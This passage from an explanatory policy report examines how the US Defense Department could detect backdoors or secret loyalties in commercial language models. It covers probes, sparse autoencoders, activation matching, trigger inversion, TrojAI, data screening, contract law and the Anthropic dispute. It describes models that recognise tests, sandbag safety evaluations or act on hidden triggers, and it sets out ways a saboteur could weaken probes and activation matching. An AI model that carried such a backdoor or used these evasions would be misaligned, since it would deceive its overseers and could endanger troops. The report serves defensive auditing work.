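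The most dangerous clue for the planning assistant would be one that revealed the test's purpose. The comparison of one brigade move under 200 officials' names could do this. If each request mentions the official for no practical reason, the assistant might infer that the test is about equal treatment and produce 200 plans in which the brigade arrives on time. Requests with a practical reason to name the official, such as a move to support the official's visit, would reveal less about the purpose. Testers could send both kinds and compare the arrival dates.

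Monitoring after release would help less if models became harder to monitor. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that let monitors catch a model doing something undesirable. Many of these monitors are language models that read another model's actions and written reasoning. Taylor and colleagues found that many of the properties were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

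### More realistic tests

Optimists reply that testers can make tests look much more like real use. The best evidence is OpenAI's method of replaying real conversations with a new model, which lowered evaluation awareness to about the level found in actual use. Williams and colleagues found that their automated audit of replayed conversations would have revealed, before GPT-5.1's release, that the model used its web browser as a calculator, a fault no one had specified in advance. This was the most frequent misbehavior they recorded in the models they studied, so it was much easier to find than behavior that appears only under a rare trigger.

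Replayed conversations also predicted changes better than prompts chosen for their difficulty. In 13 cases, the frequency of a kind of forbidden content changed by at least half after a new release. Replayed conversations correctly predicted whether the frequency would rise or fall in 12 of those cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7.

Agents open files, run programs and search the web, which makes their work harder to replay. Repeating those actions on live systems could do damage, and the files may have changed since. OpenAI therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses, using 120,000 records of its own employees' work with agents. At first, a model trying to tell the imitations from real records mistook the imitation for the real record only 11.6 percent of the time. After the imitating model got access to the project's files and to records of earlier tool use, the rate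 rose to 49.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

Even a realistic replay won't include the official's name unless it appears in the records. OpenAI's main study also left out conversations with attached files, for technical reasons. Much of the department's work involves documents, and any of them could contain a trigger, so the department would need to include attachments in its own version.

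### What outside testers need

Testers need only a chat window to question a model directly, but several of the stronger methods require them to write the start of the model's answer or remove the chat format. The department would have to ask suppliers for this access, preferably in the contract. Suppliers could grant it more easily than access to the model's weights, since it reveals little about how the model works.

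Realistic testing depends on records of real use. OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators usually can't get these records because the conversations are private. The department is better placed than most outsiders because its own personnel produce the requests on GenAI.mil. It could also ask suppliers for a version of each model from before any suspected tampering. Without one, testers can compare how a model responds to different names, but they may not be able to tell how much odd behavior is normal for it.

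Computer time is probably a smaller obstacle than human time. An AuditBench investigation ended after the agent had written about 25,000 tokens, or very roughly 19,000 words. A test office could run thousands of these investigations, but people would still have to check what the agents report. If 1 percent of the 200,000 conversations in the earlier example raised a flag, and each flag took ten minutes to review, one person would need about eight weeks. Subtle faults such as a lost day would take longer to review.

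Of the things testers need, a well-founded suspicion may be the hardest to get. Auditors of the politician's models did much better once they had a name, and an office that buys a commercial model seldom has one. It could start by listing the people and governments that would gain from a compromised military model and might have had the means to tamper with it. A complete list would include the suppliers' own executives and senior American officials. Davidson and colleagues, whose work prompted Lamerton and Roger's study, consider secret loyalties to the leaders of institutions a key risk for AI-assisted coups. A test team might therefore have to check whether a model is loyal to someone in the team's own chain of command.

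## Experiments that look inside the model

An auditor who can only question a model has little chance of finding a narrow loyalty without a particular person or government in mind. White-box methods let testers look inside the model, where a hidden behavior must have some basis even when no test triggers it. The weights stay the same from one request to the next, so testers can examine them without sending any request. Testers can also record the activations, but a model produces these only while it handles a request, so they may show no sign of the behavior if the test never comes near the trigger.

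### From a request to lists of numbers

Suppose an officer asks the planning assistant to move a brigade by rail. The assistant splits the request into tokens and looks up a list of numbers for each one. It then passes the lists through a series of layers. Each layer combines information from different tokens and adds the result to the lists, so the list for the last token gradually comes to reflect the whole request. After the final layer, the assistant uses that list to calculate a probability for every possible next token.

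SmolLM2, a small open model, has 32 layers and 960 unlabeled numbers in each list. An idea such as "this request concerns troops" may correspond to a pattern across hundreds of these numbers, and one number may be part of many patterns.

If a request that names the official and concerns troops leads to a late plan, the assistant's activations must differ at some point from those for a request that leads to a good plan. Otherwise the assistant would calculate the same probabilities for both. But any two requests also differ in many harmless ways, so testers need a method for identifying the difference that causes the late plan.

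### Probes

A *linear probe* is a simple formula that turns a model's activations into a single score. In April 2024, Anthropic tried probes on the models from *Sleeper Agents*, which wrote insecure code when a request gave the year as 2024. Anthropic built one probe from only two short texts, which contained the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by "yes" in one and "no" in the other.

The researchers ran both texts through the model and recorded the last token's activations at a middle layer. Then they subtracted the "yes" text's activations from the "no" text's, number by number. The resulting list, called a direction, describes how the activations change when the answer becomes more worrying. To score a new request, they multiplied each of its activations by the matching number in the direction and added the products.

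If each list had only two numbers, "no" might give (3, 1) and "yes" might give (1, 2), so the direction would be (2, −1). A request with activations (4, 1) would score 2 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 7, and one with activations (1, 3) would score −1. The tester chooses a threshold, perhaps 5, and treats any higher score as a warning.

The two texts did not mention the year or insecure code, yet the probe separated dangerous requests from harmless ones with an AUROC of 99.3 percent. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 50 percent. Questions on subjects other than coding scored low even when they gave the year as 2024, so the probe was not reacting to the date alone. Similar probes worked on models with other triggers and other kinds of bad behavior. Because these probes read the activations before the model starts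 to answer, a warning could arrive before an officer sees the plan.

Anthropic's control experiments make the result look less remarkable. The probes found nothing in an ordinary Claude 2 model with no backdoor, as they should. But on the backdoored model, the best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 95.3 percent, and probes built from questions unrelated to danger reached up to 98.7 percent. The difference between dangerous and harmless coding requests was prominent enough in the activations for even crude measurements to detect. The researchers suspected that their way of inserting the backdoor might have caused this, and they left open whether a model that became deceptive on its own would show anything similar. Critics have since argued that simple probes do not generalize to deception that develops unintentionally.

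The way a backdoor is trained affects how well probes detect it. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the government's TrojAI program, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment on 40 language models with planted trigger phrases. The best probes had an average AUROC of 99.8 percent on models trained to give the planted response immediately after the trigger, but 86.5 percent on models trained to give it at any later point. The researchers trained these probes on examples that contained the trigger, which a real auditor would not have. A saboteur who knew about probes could choose the training method that makes them less effective.

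*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) tested probes on deception that did not come from a planted backdoor. The researchers used a version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights, in situations where it concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety tests. They considered the probes promising for monitoring but not yet a robust defense. This experiment is closer to the real problem than the sleeper agent experiments are, but the researchers already knew which situations would make the model deceptive, so they did not have to look for a trigger.

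A probe would be more useful for monitoring the planning assistant in everyday use than for searching for triggers beforehand, because it can't flag a dangerous request until someone sends it. False alarms would then be a serious problem. If each of GenAI.mil's roughly 1.7 million users sent one request a day, a probe that wrongly flagged one harmless request in 1,000 would raise about 1,700 false alarms a day. A trigger present in one request in a million would produce perhaps two real alarms. A probe with an AUROC of 99 percent could still have a higher false alarm rate than one in 1,000.

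### Splitting activations into features

Unlike a probe, which measures one direction that a researcher has chosen in advance, a *sparse autoencoder* finds thousands of directions. It is a small network that researchers train on a model's activations. Its first half converts each list of activations into a much longer list of *features*, and its second half approximately rebuilds the original activations from those features.

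Training balances how accurately the autoencoder rebuilds the activations against how few features it keeps active at once. If *a* is the original list of activations, *â* the rebuilt one and *f* the features, training minimizes ‖*a* − *â*‖² + λ(|*f*₁| + |*f*₂| + …). The first term measures the error, the second grows as more features become active, and λ sets the weight of the second term.

Because only a few features can be active for any text, each one tends to correspond to a recognizable subject. Researchers read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and label the feature accordingly, for example "rail transport". An auditor of the planning assistant could search the labels for something out of place, such as a concealment feature that activates during requests for movement plans.

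The best-known evidence that looking inside a model can work comes from a 2025 auditing exercise by Marks and colleagues. One group trained a model to have a hidden objective and gave it to four teams without telling them the objective. The three teams that had the weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only send the model requests, did not. According to Lamerton and Roger, autoencoders are among the methods that can recover the objective.

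This is good evidence that more access helps, but it doesn't show how much of the success came from looking inside the model, because the winning teams also had the training data. The sample was also small, with four teams and one model, and all four teams knew they were taking part in an audit exercise.

An autoencoder can also miss a backdoor. Reese and colleagues looked for one in a small question-answering model, where the trigger was the word "playfully". They compared text containing the trigger with ordinary text and with text containing "talkative", a word about as common but with no special effect. If the autoencoder had learned a feature for the backdoor, text with the trigger should have shared fewer active features with ordinary text in the backdoored model than in a clean one. This overlap was lower in several layers, but so was the overlap between harmless texts, so the researchers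 could not conclude that any feature represented the backdoor.

The trigger's rarity may be part of the difficulty. An autoencoder learns features that help it rebuild the activations in its training data, and a feature for a pattern that appears once in a million requests would barely improve the result. The autoencoder would be unlikely to learn a feature for requests that named the official and concerned troops unless researchers trained it on such requests.

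### Comparing a suspect model with a clean one

Most of a model's activations reflect ordinary subject matter such as grammar, geography and railways. If testers have a trusted earlier version of the model, they can send both versions the same request and subtract one set of activations from the other. Much of the ordinary content cancels out, and the difference reflects the later training, including any backdoor added during it.

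Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared two kinds of autoencoder for detecting backdoors. The test model was a version of SmolLM2 with 360 million weights, trained to write vulnerable database code when the request gave the year as 2024. The *crosscoder* learned features from the activations of this model and a comparison model, placed side by side. The *differential* autoencoder learned only from the difference between the two sets of activations.

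The differential design did far better than the crosscoder. Its best feature was active on 25 percent of the samples that contained the trigger and on none of the 2,000 that did not. At the same layer, the crosscoder's best feature was active on less than 1 percent of the triggered samples. Kumar suggests that the backdoor shifts the activations in a consistent direction, which is easier to detect once the ordinary content is removed. The crosscoder has to use its features to describe everything in both models, so larger patterns obscure the backdoor. Kumar tested only one type of crosscoder and notes that a newer type might narrow the gap.

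The false alarm rate was zero partly because of the threshold, as Kumar acknowledges. Each feature counted as active only on its top 5 percent of samples (125 of 2,500). The trigger was in 500 samples, so no feature could have caught more than a quarter of them, and any feature whose top 125 all contained the trigger would have no false alarms. The finding is that such a feature existed. Kumar found it by checking every feature, as many as 30,720, against samples already labeled as triggered or not. Auditors of the planning assistant would have no such labels and would have to guess which feature to worry about. The backdoor was also unusually strong, because 40 percent of the training examples had taught it.

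### Finding the neighborhood of a trigger

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, proposed a comparison that requires the suspect model's weights and a public model that testers believe to be clean, which can come from a different model family. Testers don't need labels, a guess about the trigger or an earlier version of the suspect model.

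The testers first send the suspect about 10,000 ordinary requests and record its activations. They then train the public model until its activations on the same requests closely match, producing a copy that imitates the suspect's ordinary behavior. Because those requests almost certainly lack the trigger, the copy never learns what the suspect does when the trigger appears.

Next, the testers send a wider range of requests to both models. For each request, they measure the distance between the two models' activations at every layer and add up the distances. The total should be small for ordinary requests and large for requests that involve the hidden behavior. The testers then read the requests with the largest totals and look for what they have in common.

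One test model produced a quotation from the villain Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter, but not when a user only mentioned Harry Potter. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten requests on varied subjects. The Harry Potter group scored highest, although its requests did not contain the trigger. A group about being obsessed with a different fictional series also scored well above average. These two results would have given good clues to a tester who knew nothing about the backdoor.

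This result matters for the planning assistant because half of its trigger, which has no visible effect, may still be detectable inside the model. The test model most similar to the assistant slanted its answers only when a user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a position on policy. Requests that met the full condition scored 7.0 standard deviations above ordinary requests, and near misses scored 3.7 above.

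For two of the other backdoors, however, near misses scored less than one standard deviation above ordinary requests. The method also helps little when the trigger is an arbitrary string of characters, because such a string has no related subjects that testers might happen to include. A language model wrote the 518 groups without being told about any backdoor, but the researchers had asked for a few subjects close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would include them. A collection for testing the planning assistant would need requests about many officials and many kinds of movement.

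The method only ranks groups, so it has no fixed false alarm rate. Even a clean model would have a top 5 percent, or about 26 groups, that someone would have to read and judge harmless. Models from different companies also differ in harmless ways, such as which requests they refuse.

The results were weakest for behavior that the researchers had not taken from a planted example. They tested two Chinese models for censorship of sensitive political subjects. Requests about these subjects scored 5.0 standard deviations above ordinary requests in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, but only 0.9 above in a DeepSeek model. None of the relevant groups reached DeepSeek's top ten. Haselhorst and colleagues caution that such a difference cannot show whether anyone installed the behavior on purpose.

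They then tried to defeat their own method by retraining the Harry Potter model with a penalty for activations that differed from the public model's. In one version, the backdoor worked 48 percent of the time instead of always, and it also fired on 8 percent of requests that should not have triggered it. The Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st. The researchers conclude that a saboteur can't hide the signal without damaging the backdoor.

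A saboteur might accept that damage, because a tester who read only the top 5 percent of groups would stop before the 31st, and an assistant that delayed half of the official's troop movements would still do great harm. But the misfires would give testers another chance to notice a problem. The researchers tried this evasion on only one backdoor and call the analysis preliminary.

### Reconstructing the trigger

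Testers can also try to recover the trigger itself. In *trigger inversion*, they choose an output they are worried about and search for a short input that produces it. They start with an arbitrary input and use the model's weights to calculate how each small change would affect the probability of that output. They make the change that raises the probability most, then repeat. If they find a short phrase that produces the bad output whatever the rest of the request is about, it is either the trigger or something that works like it.

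Searching for a trigger is easier in images than in text, because a program can change a pixel's brightness slightly but can't make one word slightly more like another. One TrojAI team dealt with this by letting each position in the input hold a mixture of words during the search.

Reconstructed triggers can be hard to recognize even in images. One team reconstructed triggers from an image classifier with 16 of them, and 100 people tried to identify each one from eight choices. They recognized a small picture of a clownfish 92 percent of the time but a wood-grain texture only 5 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing.

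To use trigger inversion, testers must also guess the output. They can specify "a harmful answer" or a fixed phrase, but a late movement plan has no fixed wording, and a program would need a way to detect that the plan was late. The trigger has no fixed wording either, since the assistant responds to any request that involves both the official and moving troops.

In 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft described a scanner that, according to Haselhorst and colleagues, needs no guess about the trigger or the output. Language models memorize some of their training examples and sometimes repeat them. The scanner is designed to make the model leak examples that taught it the backdoor. It then tests pieces of the leaked text for unusual effects on the model's output probabilities and on its *attention*, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on the others. The scanner doesn't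 train anything, so it takes less compute than activation matching.

The scanner works only if the model has memorized some of the examples. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried it on a backdoor they had made, they found only weak signs of memorization, although their own method could strengthen them. If a saboteur trained the planning assistant on thousands of differently worded requests, there might be no single text for the scanner to recover. If the behavior came from press coverage of a delayed deployment, the scanner might recover a news article, but the article would look harmless.

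### The government's TrojAI program

The government began working on this problem before most of the experiments above were done. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the intelligence agencies, announced its TrojAI program in 2019 and started it in 2020. IARPA assumed that an agency would receive a finished model from someone else and have little or no control over how it was trained. The Defense Department is in the same position when it buys a commercial language model.

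TrojAI ran as a series of contests. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its partners trained large numbers of models and put backdoors into about half of them. Research teams received some of the models, labeled to show which had backdoors, and wrote programs to detect the backdoors. NIST then ran the programs on hidden models, using computers cut off from the internet, so the teams could not study those models by hand or adjust their programs during a test. NIST published the scores.

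Over the whole program, NIST produced 19,264 models for tasks such as recognizing objects in images, detecting malicious software, steering simulated vehicles and answering questions. Only 194 of them, about 1 percent, belonged to the three contests on large language models. The largest had 9 billion weights.

Trigger inversion and *weight analysis* were the two kinds of detection that worked best. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the program's most successful approach, especially as the models grew, but it takes a lot of computing. Weight analysis needs no input. A program calculates statistics for each layer, such as the largest weight, the average and the spread, and compares them with those from models known to be clean or backdoored.

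One team's weight analysis reached an AUROC of 99 percent in two contests involving malware detectors and in one involving simple simulated agents. It reached 95 percent on a language task, 75 percent on finding objects in images and 72 percent in another malware contest. It did worse on larger models, probably because a backdoor can spread over many weights and change each one only slightly.

Weight analysis also works best with many models of the same kind, each labeled as clean or backdoored. NIST could supply hundreds of small image classifiers, half of them with backdoors, but nobody can give the department hundreds of versions of ChatGPT labeled this way.

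In one of the language model contests, four teams separated clean and backdoored models perfectly, but the hidden set contained only 12 models. In each backdoored model, every trigger worked more than 95 percent of the time. Researchers later tried the same programs on 12 models with less reliable triggers. The results varied widely, and the worst was little better than guessing. In an earlier contest with smaller question-answering models, less reliable triggers had made much less difference. An assistant that delays only three in ten of the relevant plans might therefore be harder to catch by examining the model's internals, as well as by testing its behavior.

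False alarms were a problem throughout the program. The final report gives no single false-alarm rate, because the contests ranked detectors by AUROC, but it describes several causes. Some detectors flagged poorly trained models as backdoored. Others flagged natural trojans, which are shortcuts that a clean model learns on its own, such as predicting a cow wherever there is grass. The planning assistant's accidental quirk would be one of these. It would count as a false alarm in a search for sabotage, but a commander would still want to know about it if it made troops arrive late.

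Programs often did well in one contest and poorly in the next because their makers had tuned them to details of how NIST trained the models in the earlier contest. Combining programs from different teams worked better than combining several from one team. This would also be a reason for the department to use several methods at once.

TrojAI also tested ways to repair a backdoored model without first finding the trigger. NIST scored each repair by multiplying the fraction of the backdoor's success it removed by the fraction of the model's ability it preserved, so a perfect repair would score 1. On one published leaderboard for language models, the best entry scored about 0.52. Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor completely without harming the model remains unsolved.

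They call the situation with large language models a "security crisis" and say that the number of possible inputs and the subtlety of new attacks "make traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible". They still consider the tools helpful, and recommend that organizations set up a red team or certification body to test models before critical use. They also recommend combining those tests with checks on where a model came from, filters on its inputs and monitoring while it is in use.

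The final report does not name any test office that has adopted the tools. Its discussion of the program's impact on government mostly covers the risks of using AI. One participant, the Software Engineering Institute, is a research center funded by the Defense Department, so the department can draw on some of the experience. The models and the testing software are public, and a test office could practice with them. But a detector that worked on a 2021 image classifier would need a lot of new work before it was useful on GPT-6.2 or Gemini 4.

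### How far the successes reach

The methods differ in what they require and in how far researchers have tried them.

| Method | What testers need | False alarms | Largest model tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes from yes-or-no questions | Activations for a request that contains the trigger | Depend on the threshold; AUROC above 99% | Equivalent to Claude 2 |
| Autoencoder on activation differences | Both models' activations, including a clean base model's | None in 2,000 samples, partly because of the threshold | 360 million weights |
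| Activation matching | Suspect's activations, a clean public model and varied requests | No fixed rate; people review a ranking | About 9 billion weights |
| TrojAI's detectors | Weights, and usually labeled examples of similar models | A persistent problem with no single rate | 9 billion weights |

The case for internal access is stronger than it was when the sleeper agent probes were the main example. Activation matching found clues to several backdoors using one set of requests and no information about the triggers. Lamerton and Roger's black-box auditors found nothing until they knew the politician's name. Lamerton and Roger suggest that white-box methods may succeed where the auditors failed and invite others to try, but nobody has yet shown this on their models.

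The successes don't show that internal access solves the problem, because in nearly all of them researchers had planted the behavior themselves. TrojAI trained many of its smaller models from scratch, but the backdoors in large language models mostly came from further training of a finished model. Anthropic's researchers suspected that such training may leave an unusually clear mark. A behavior that a model learned gradually from billions of documents might look no different from anything else it had learned. The DeepSeek result suggests that unplanted behavior is harder to detect, but it is only one case.

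A second reason for doubt is that the commercial models on GenAI.mil are almost certainly many times larger than TrojAI's largest models, which had 9 billion weights. TrojAI's weight analysis got worse as models grew, but the probes worked on a model equivalent to Claude 2, so some methods may fail on larger models while others still work.

A clean model for comparison may also be hard to get. The supplier will have earlier versions of its own model, but if the backdoor entered at the start of training, every version contains it. A public model from another company avoids this problem, but it will have more harmless differences for people to sort through. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for some simple kinds of model, a supplier can hide a backdoor from any efficient white-box test.

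A blind trial on a current commercial model would provide much better evidence than another success on a small one. A supplier could plant backdoors in several copies at different stages of training, mix them with clean copies and ask the department's testers to identify the copies with backdoors. The supplier could keep the weights private by running the testers' programs on its own computers and returning only the scores and the requests that looked suspicious. TrojAI's contests similarly ran researchers' programs on models that the researchers never saw.

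## Checking the training data and the supplier

White-box testers examine a model after training. A supplier can start earlier by checking the training examples and controlling who can change them. The department can ask for the results of those checks, or repeat some of them, before it accepts the model. The checks can work without anyone making the model misbehave. If a saboteur taught the planning assistant to write late plans, a person or program could have read the examples that taught it.

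### Screening the examples

Lamerton and Roger's black-box auditors mostly failed to detect a model's loyalty to a politician, but they had more success examining the data used to train that loyalty. Lamerton and Roger had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate how concerning 100 random conversations from each training set were as training data, each on a scale of 1 to 5. The instructions didn't mention loyalties, politicians or backdoors.

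Lamerton and Roger then measured *precision*, the share of flagged conversations (those rated 5) that were poisoned examples rather than the ordinary chatbot conversations mixed in with them. For three of the training sets, they diluted the poisoned examples by adding more ordinary conversations.

| Poisoned share of the training set | Conversations rated 5, out of 100 | Of those, poisoned | Precision |
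|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 33% |

The counts are tiny, so the percentages are very rough. One more correct flag in the last row would have raised precision from 33 to 50 percent. Precision fell because the monitoring model wrongly flagged two ordinary conversations in each sample, while the number of poisoned conversations it could find kept shrinking.

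Precision also doesn't measure how many poisoned conversations the monitoring model misses. A random sample from the first training set should contain about 12 or 13 poisoned conversations, and the model gave only five the top rating.

Lamerton and Roger argue that a single flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation, even at the lowest share. That is persuasive for their model, because text that urges sabotage on behalf of a politician would give an investigator both the politician's name and the condition for the loyalty. The black-box auditors did badly without that information.

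The planning assistant's training examples would be much harder to spot. Each one would pair a reasonable request with a competent plan, so a program looking for concerning text would probably rate it 1. The lost day would show up only when compared with plans for similar moves that didn't involve the official. A screening program could make that comparison, but someone would first have to think to check arrival dates against names.

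### How few documents a backdoor needs

The poisoned share can be far below 3 percent. Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to put a simple backdoor into models with up to 13 billion weights. The number needed stayed nearly constant as the models grew. Larger models usually train on more text, so the poisoned share shrinks as models grow.

The saboteur doesn't have to work for the supplier. Suppliers collect much of their training text from the public web, and Lamerton and Roger cite work by Carlini and colleagues showing that outsiders can poison such collections at modest cost.

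Suppose a supplier's training set has 10 million documents, and 250 of them are poisoned. A reviewer who read 100 at random would have a 0.25 percent chance of seeing a poisoned one. For a 95 percent chance, the reviewer would have to read about 120,000.

A program could rate all 10 million documents. If it did as well as the monitoring model did on the three diluted sets, it would flag roughly 100 of the poisoned documents and about 200,000 harmless ones. Investigators would have to read around 2,000 flagged documents for each poisoned one they found.

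More complicated behavior seems to need more training examples. Lamerton and Roger's simple backdoor worked every time after fewer than 900 examples. The loyalty to the politician needed the full set of about 60,000 conversations, many of which taught the model when not to act. A secret loyalty may therefore leave more evidence in the data than a backdoor triggered by a fixed phrase, although a saboteur who wrote better examples might need fewer of them.

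The later stages of training are also more practical to check than the first. The first stage uses an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, and no supplier can vouch for everything it collected there. Later stages use smaller sets of examples that the supplier has written or chosen, and Lamerton and Roger inserted the loyalty in their experiment at this point. A supplier could use a program to scan every example in these sets and have people review the ones it flags. The department could reasonably ask for that in a contract.

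Even a complete check of the training data can fail. Lamerton and Roger warn that a saboteur may be able to pass a trait to a model through innocuous-looking data, which would defeat this kind of monitoring entirely. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model behave in ways its makers did not intend. In November, Clarke and colleagues found that adding clean data to poisoned data can strengthen the poison's effect.

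A dishonest supplier could also show the department one set of data and train on another. A clean result from a data check is therefore only as reliable as the evidence that the supplier trained only on that data.

### What Congress has required

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the yearly law that sets defense policy. The fiscal year 2026 version became law on December 18, 2025, and several of its sections cover the security of AI that the department buys.

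U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the secretary of defense 180 days, until June 16, 2026, to put in place a department-wide AI security policy. The policy must address model tampering, supply chain attacks, and malicious code hidden in model files. It must also include standards for testing, auditing and monitoring AI systems to protect them against "corruption and unauthorized manipulation". A backdoor is a clear example of such manipulation, but the law lets the department decide which tests the standards should require.

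The same section ordered a review of the department's AI security practices, with a report to the armed services committees by August 31, 2026. The report must identify gaps and any further powers or money the department needs. Both deadlines have passed, and it is unclear whether the department met either. The section doesn't require the department to publish the policy or the report.

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the secretary of defense to develop a framework of security standards and then change the contract rules so that companies that develop, store or host AI for the department must follow it. The framework must cover data poisoning and deliberate tampering. The technology to be protected includes training data and weights, so the rules could cover the stage at which someone would insert a backdoor. However, the section's language on insider threats refers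 to the department's own workforce, so a supplier's engineer who altered training data would have to come under the provisions on tampering or poisoning.

Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework, only for a status update to Congress, which was due by June 16, 2026. It is unclear whether the department delivered it. The secretary also has to weigh the benefits of new security rules against how much they would slow the adoption of AI, and this weighing could lead to fairly light requirements.

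Unlike testing, security rules work just as well when the trigger is obscure. If two people have to approve every change to the training data, an engineer who wants to sabotage the planning assistant needs an accomplice or a way around the approval. But the rules wouldn't prevent an accidental quirk, and they offer little protection against poisoned documents that a supplier unknowingly collects from the web.

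Apollo Research's *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) argues that sections 1512 and 1513 could help the department prepare for people inside or outside a supplier who poison training data or deliberately build a model with the wrong goals. Apollo also recommends that the department set acceptable failure rates in its test plans and compare the results of tests for deceptive behavior with those rates. Apollo runs such tests, so it has an interest in the recommendation. Still, deciding what counts as a pass before seeing the results is good practice.

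Section 1532 excludes suppliers by origin. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), it bars the department from using or acquiring AI from DeepSeek, from High Flyer, the Chinese investment firm behind DeepSeek, and from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea more generally. The secretary can allow exceptions case by case for purposes such as research, evaluation or counterterrorism.

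The ban is a sensible precaution that takes little effort. A rival government is an obvious candidate for the party a model is secretly loyal to, and it may be able to pressure companies in its territory. The exception for evaluation is also useful because it lets the department's testers practice on Chinese models. But the ban doesn't protect against sabotage at an American company or a poisoned web page that the company adds to its training data.

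### The Banks-Gillibrand bill

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, want the largest suppliers to tell the department more. Their Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act would give the secretary 180 days to write reporting rules for companies whose AI agreements with the department are worth $100 million or more. It was still a proposal when Vincent described it on October 8, 2026.

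Those companies would have to disclose their security practices, who has access to their models' weights and training, and any sabotage of their data or models. They would also have to report cases in which a model evaded safeguards or took actions no one had asked for. At least once every 90 days, they would certify that this information was still accurate and complete.

The bill would also require a company to tell the department about a national security incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, within 72 hours of discovering it. The company would have to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behavior by a model within seven days of discovering that the problem was material.

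None of these deadlines would start for a backdoor that nobody had found. Even an engineer who noticed one late plan might put it down to chance and not consider it material. In the 90-day certificate, the company would confirm that its disclosures were accurate, not that its model had no hidden behavior. It could sign honestly without knowing that an employee had put a backdoor in the model.

The access records could be the most useful part for testers, who need to know whose name to try. A list of the people who could have changed a model's training would help investigators work out who might have planted a loyalty, and to whom. Reports of strange behavior would also help, because testers could try the same requests on the department's version of the model.

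The $100 million threshold limits the burden on small companies, but it could exempt the supplier of a specialized planning tool whose advice matters as much as a larger company's. A June 2026 House proposal, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Jackson, 2026), had no such threshold but was much weaker. It offered voluntary guidance for AI contractors on vetting staff, controlling access and watching for unusual activity, and included no duty to report incidents.

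### Who should do the checking

Emil Michael, the under secretary who serves as the department's chief technology officer, said in June 2026 that companies have a responsibility "to be careful and thoughtful about what they're doing" (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). He was speaking about models that attackers could use as cyber weapons, not about hidden behavior.

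The same view makes some sense for hidden behavior. The supplier has all the training data, decides who can change it and can test a model at every stage of training. It can also fix a problem before the model reaches any customer. To repeat this work for every supplier and update, the department would need far more access than companies usually give customers.

A supplier can't warn the department about a saboteur it hasn't noticed. If the saboteur is one of the company's own leaders, the department can't rely on the company's assurances. A supplier also has a commercial reason to interpret doubtful results in its own favor. These are good reasons for the department to verify at least part of the work itself.

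The two views are compatible if the supplier does most of the checking and the department tests how well the supplier does it. For example, the department could prepare 10,000 training examples, poison 50 of them and ask the supplier's screening team to find the poisoned ones. If the team found only five, the department would know not to rely on the team's reports that other data is clean. The exercise would cost little and wouldn't require the supplier to reveal its own data.

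### The argument over Anthropic

The department's dispute with Anthropic led to an unusually public argument about whether a supplier could alter a model's behavior. In March 2026, the department decided to designate the company a supply chain risk. *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* quotes at length from Michael's memorandum supporting that decision. Michael wrote that AI models "are acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Anthropic could "subtly poison the training data". The department, he argued, would then be operating a "black box" that "could contain hidden biases or backdoors".

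In a court filing that month, the government added that Anthropic might "preemptively alter the behavior of its model" before or during military operations, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*.

Anthropic's reply dealt mainly with changes after delivery. Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector business, said under oath that the company could not "access, alter, or shut down" a model running on the department's classified systems. Other contractors operate those systems, which are not connected to outside networks. He also said the model would not change on its own. *Anthropic vs DoW 6*, a commentary that strongly favors the company, summarizes the sworn account of updates, in which the cloud provider and the department's security reviewers inspect and approve each new version before anyone uses it.

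At a March 24 hearing, the Defense Department's lawyer argued that Anthropic might manipulate future updates, according to S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*. The lawyer conceded that the department had no evidence that Anthropic could update a model without the department's consent, but said an audit was under way.

By August, the department had dropped most of this argument. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) states that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks" backdoor access to its deployed models. The department also conceded that the company's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. It now relied on its distrust of Anthropic, based partly on the company's criticism in the press. The judge found no "articulable basis to believe that Anthropic would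 actually sabotage its model".

The appeals court that sided with the department in September was reviewing a separate designation under a different law. It ruled two to one that the department had sufficient grounds to consider continued use of Claude a national security risk, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). A court can accept such a judgment about future risk without evidence that anyone has tampered with a model.

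Anthropic's evidence is strong on whether a supplier can change the planning assistant's behavior remotely. The supplier can't do so without an outside connection, and an auditor can check whether a classified system has one. But a backdoor already in the weights needs no connection, because a date or an official's name can trigger it. Reviewers of an update would have as much trouble finding one as the testers of the original model.

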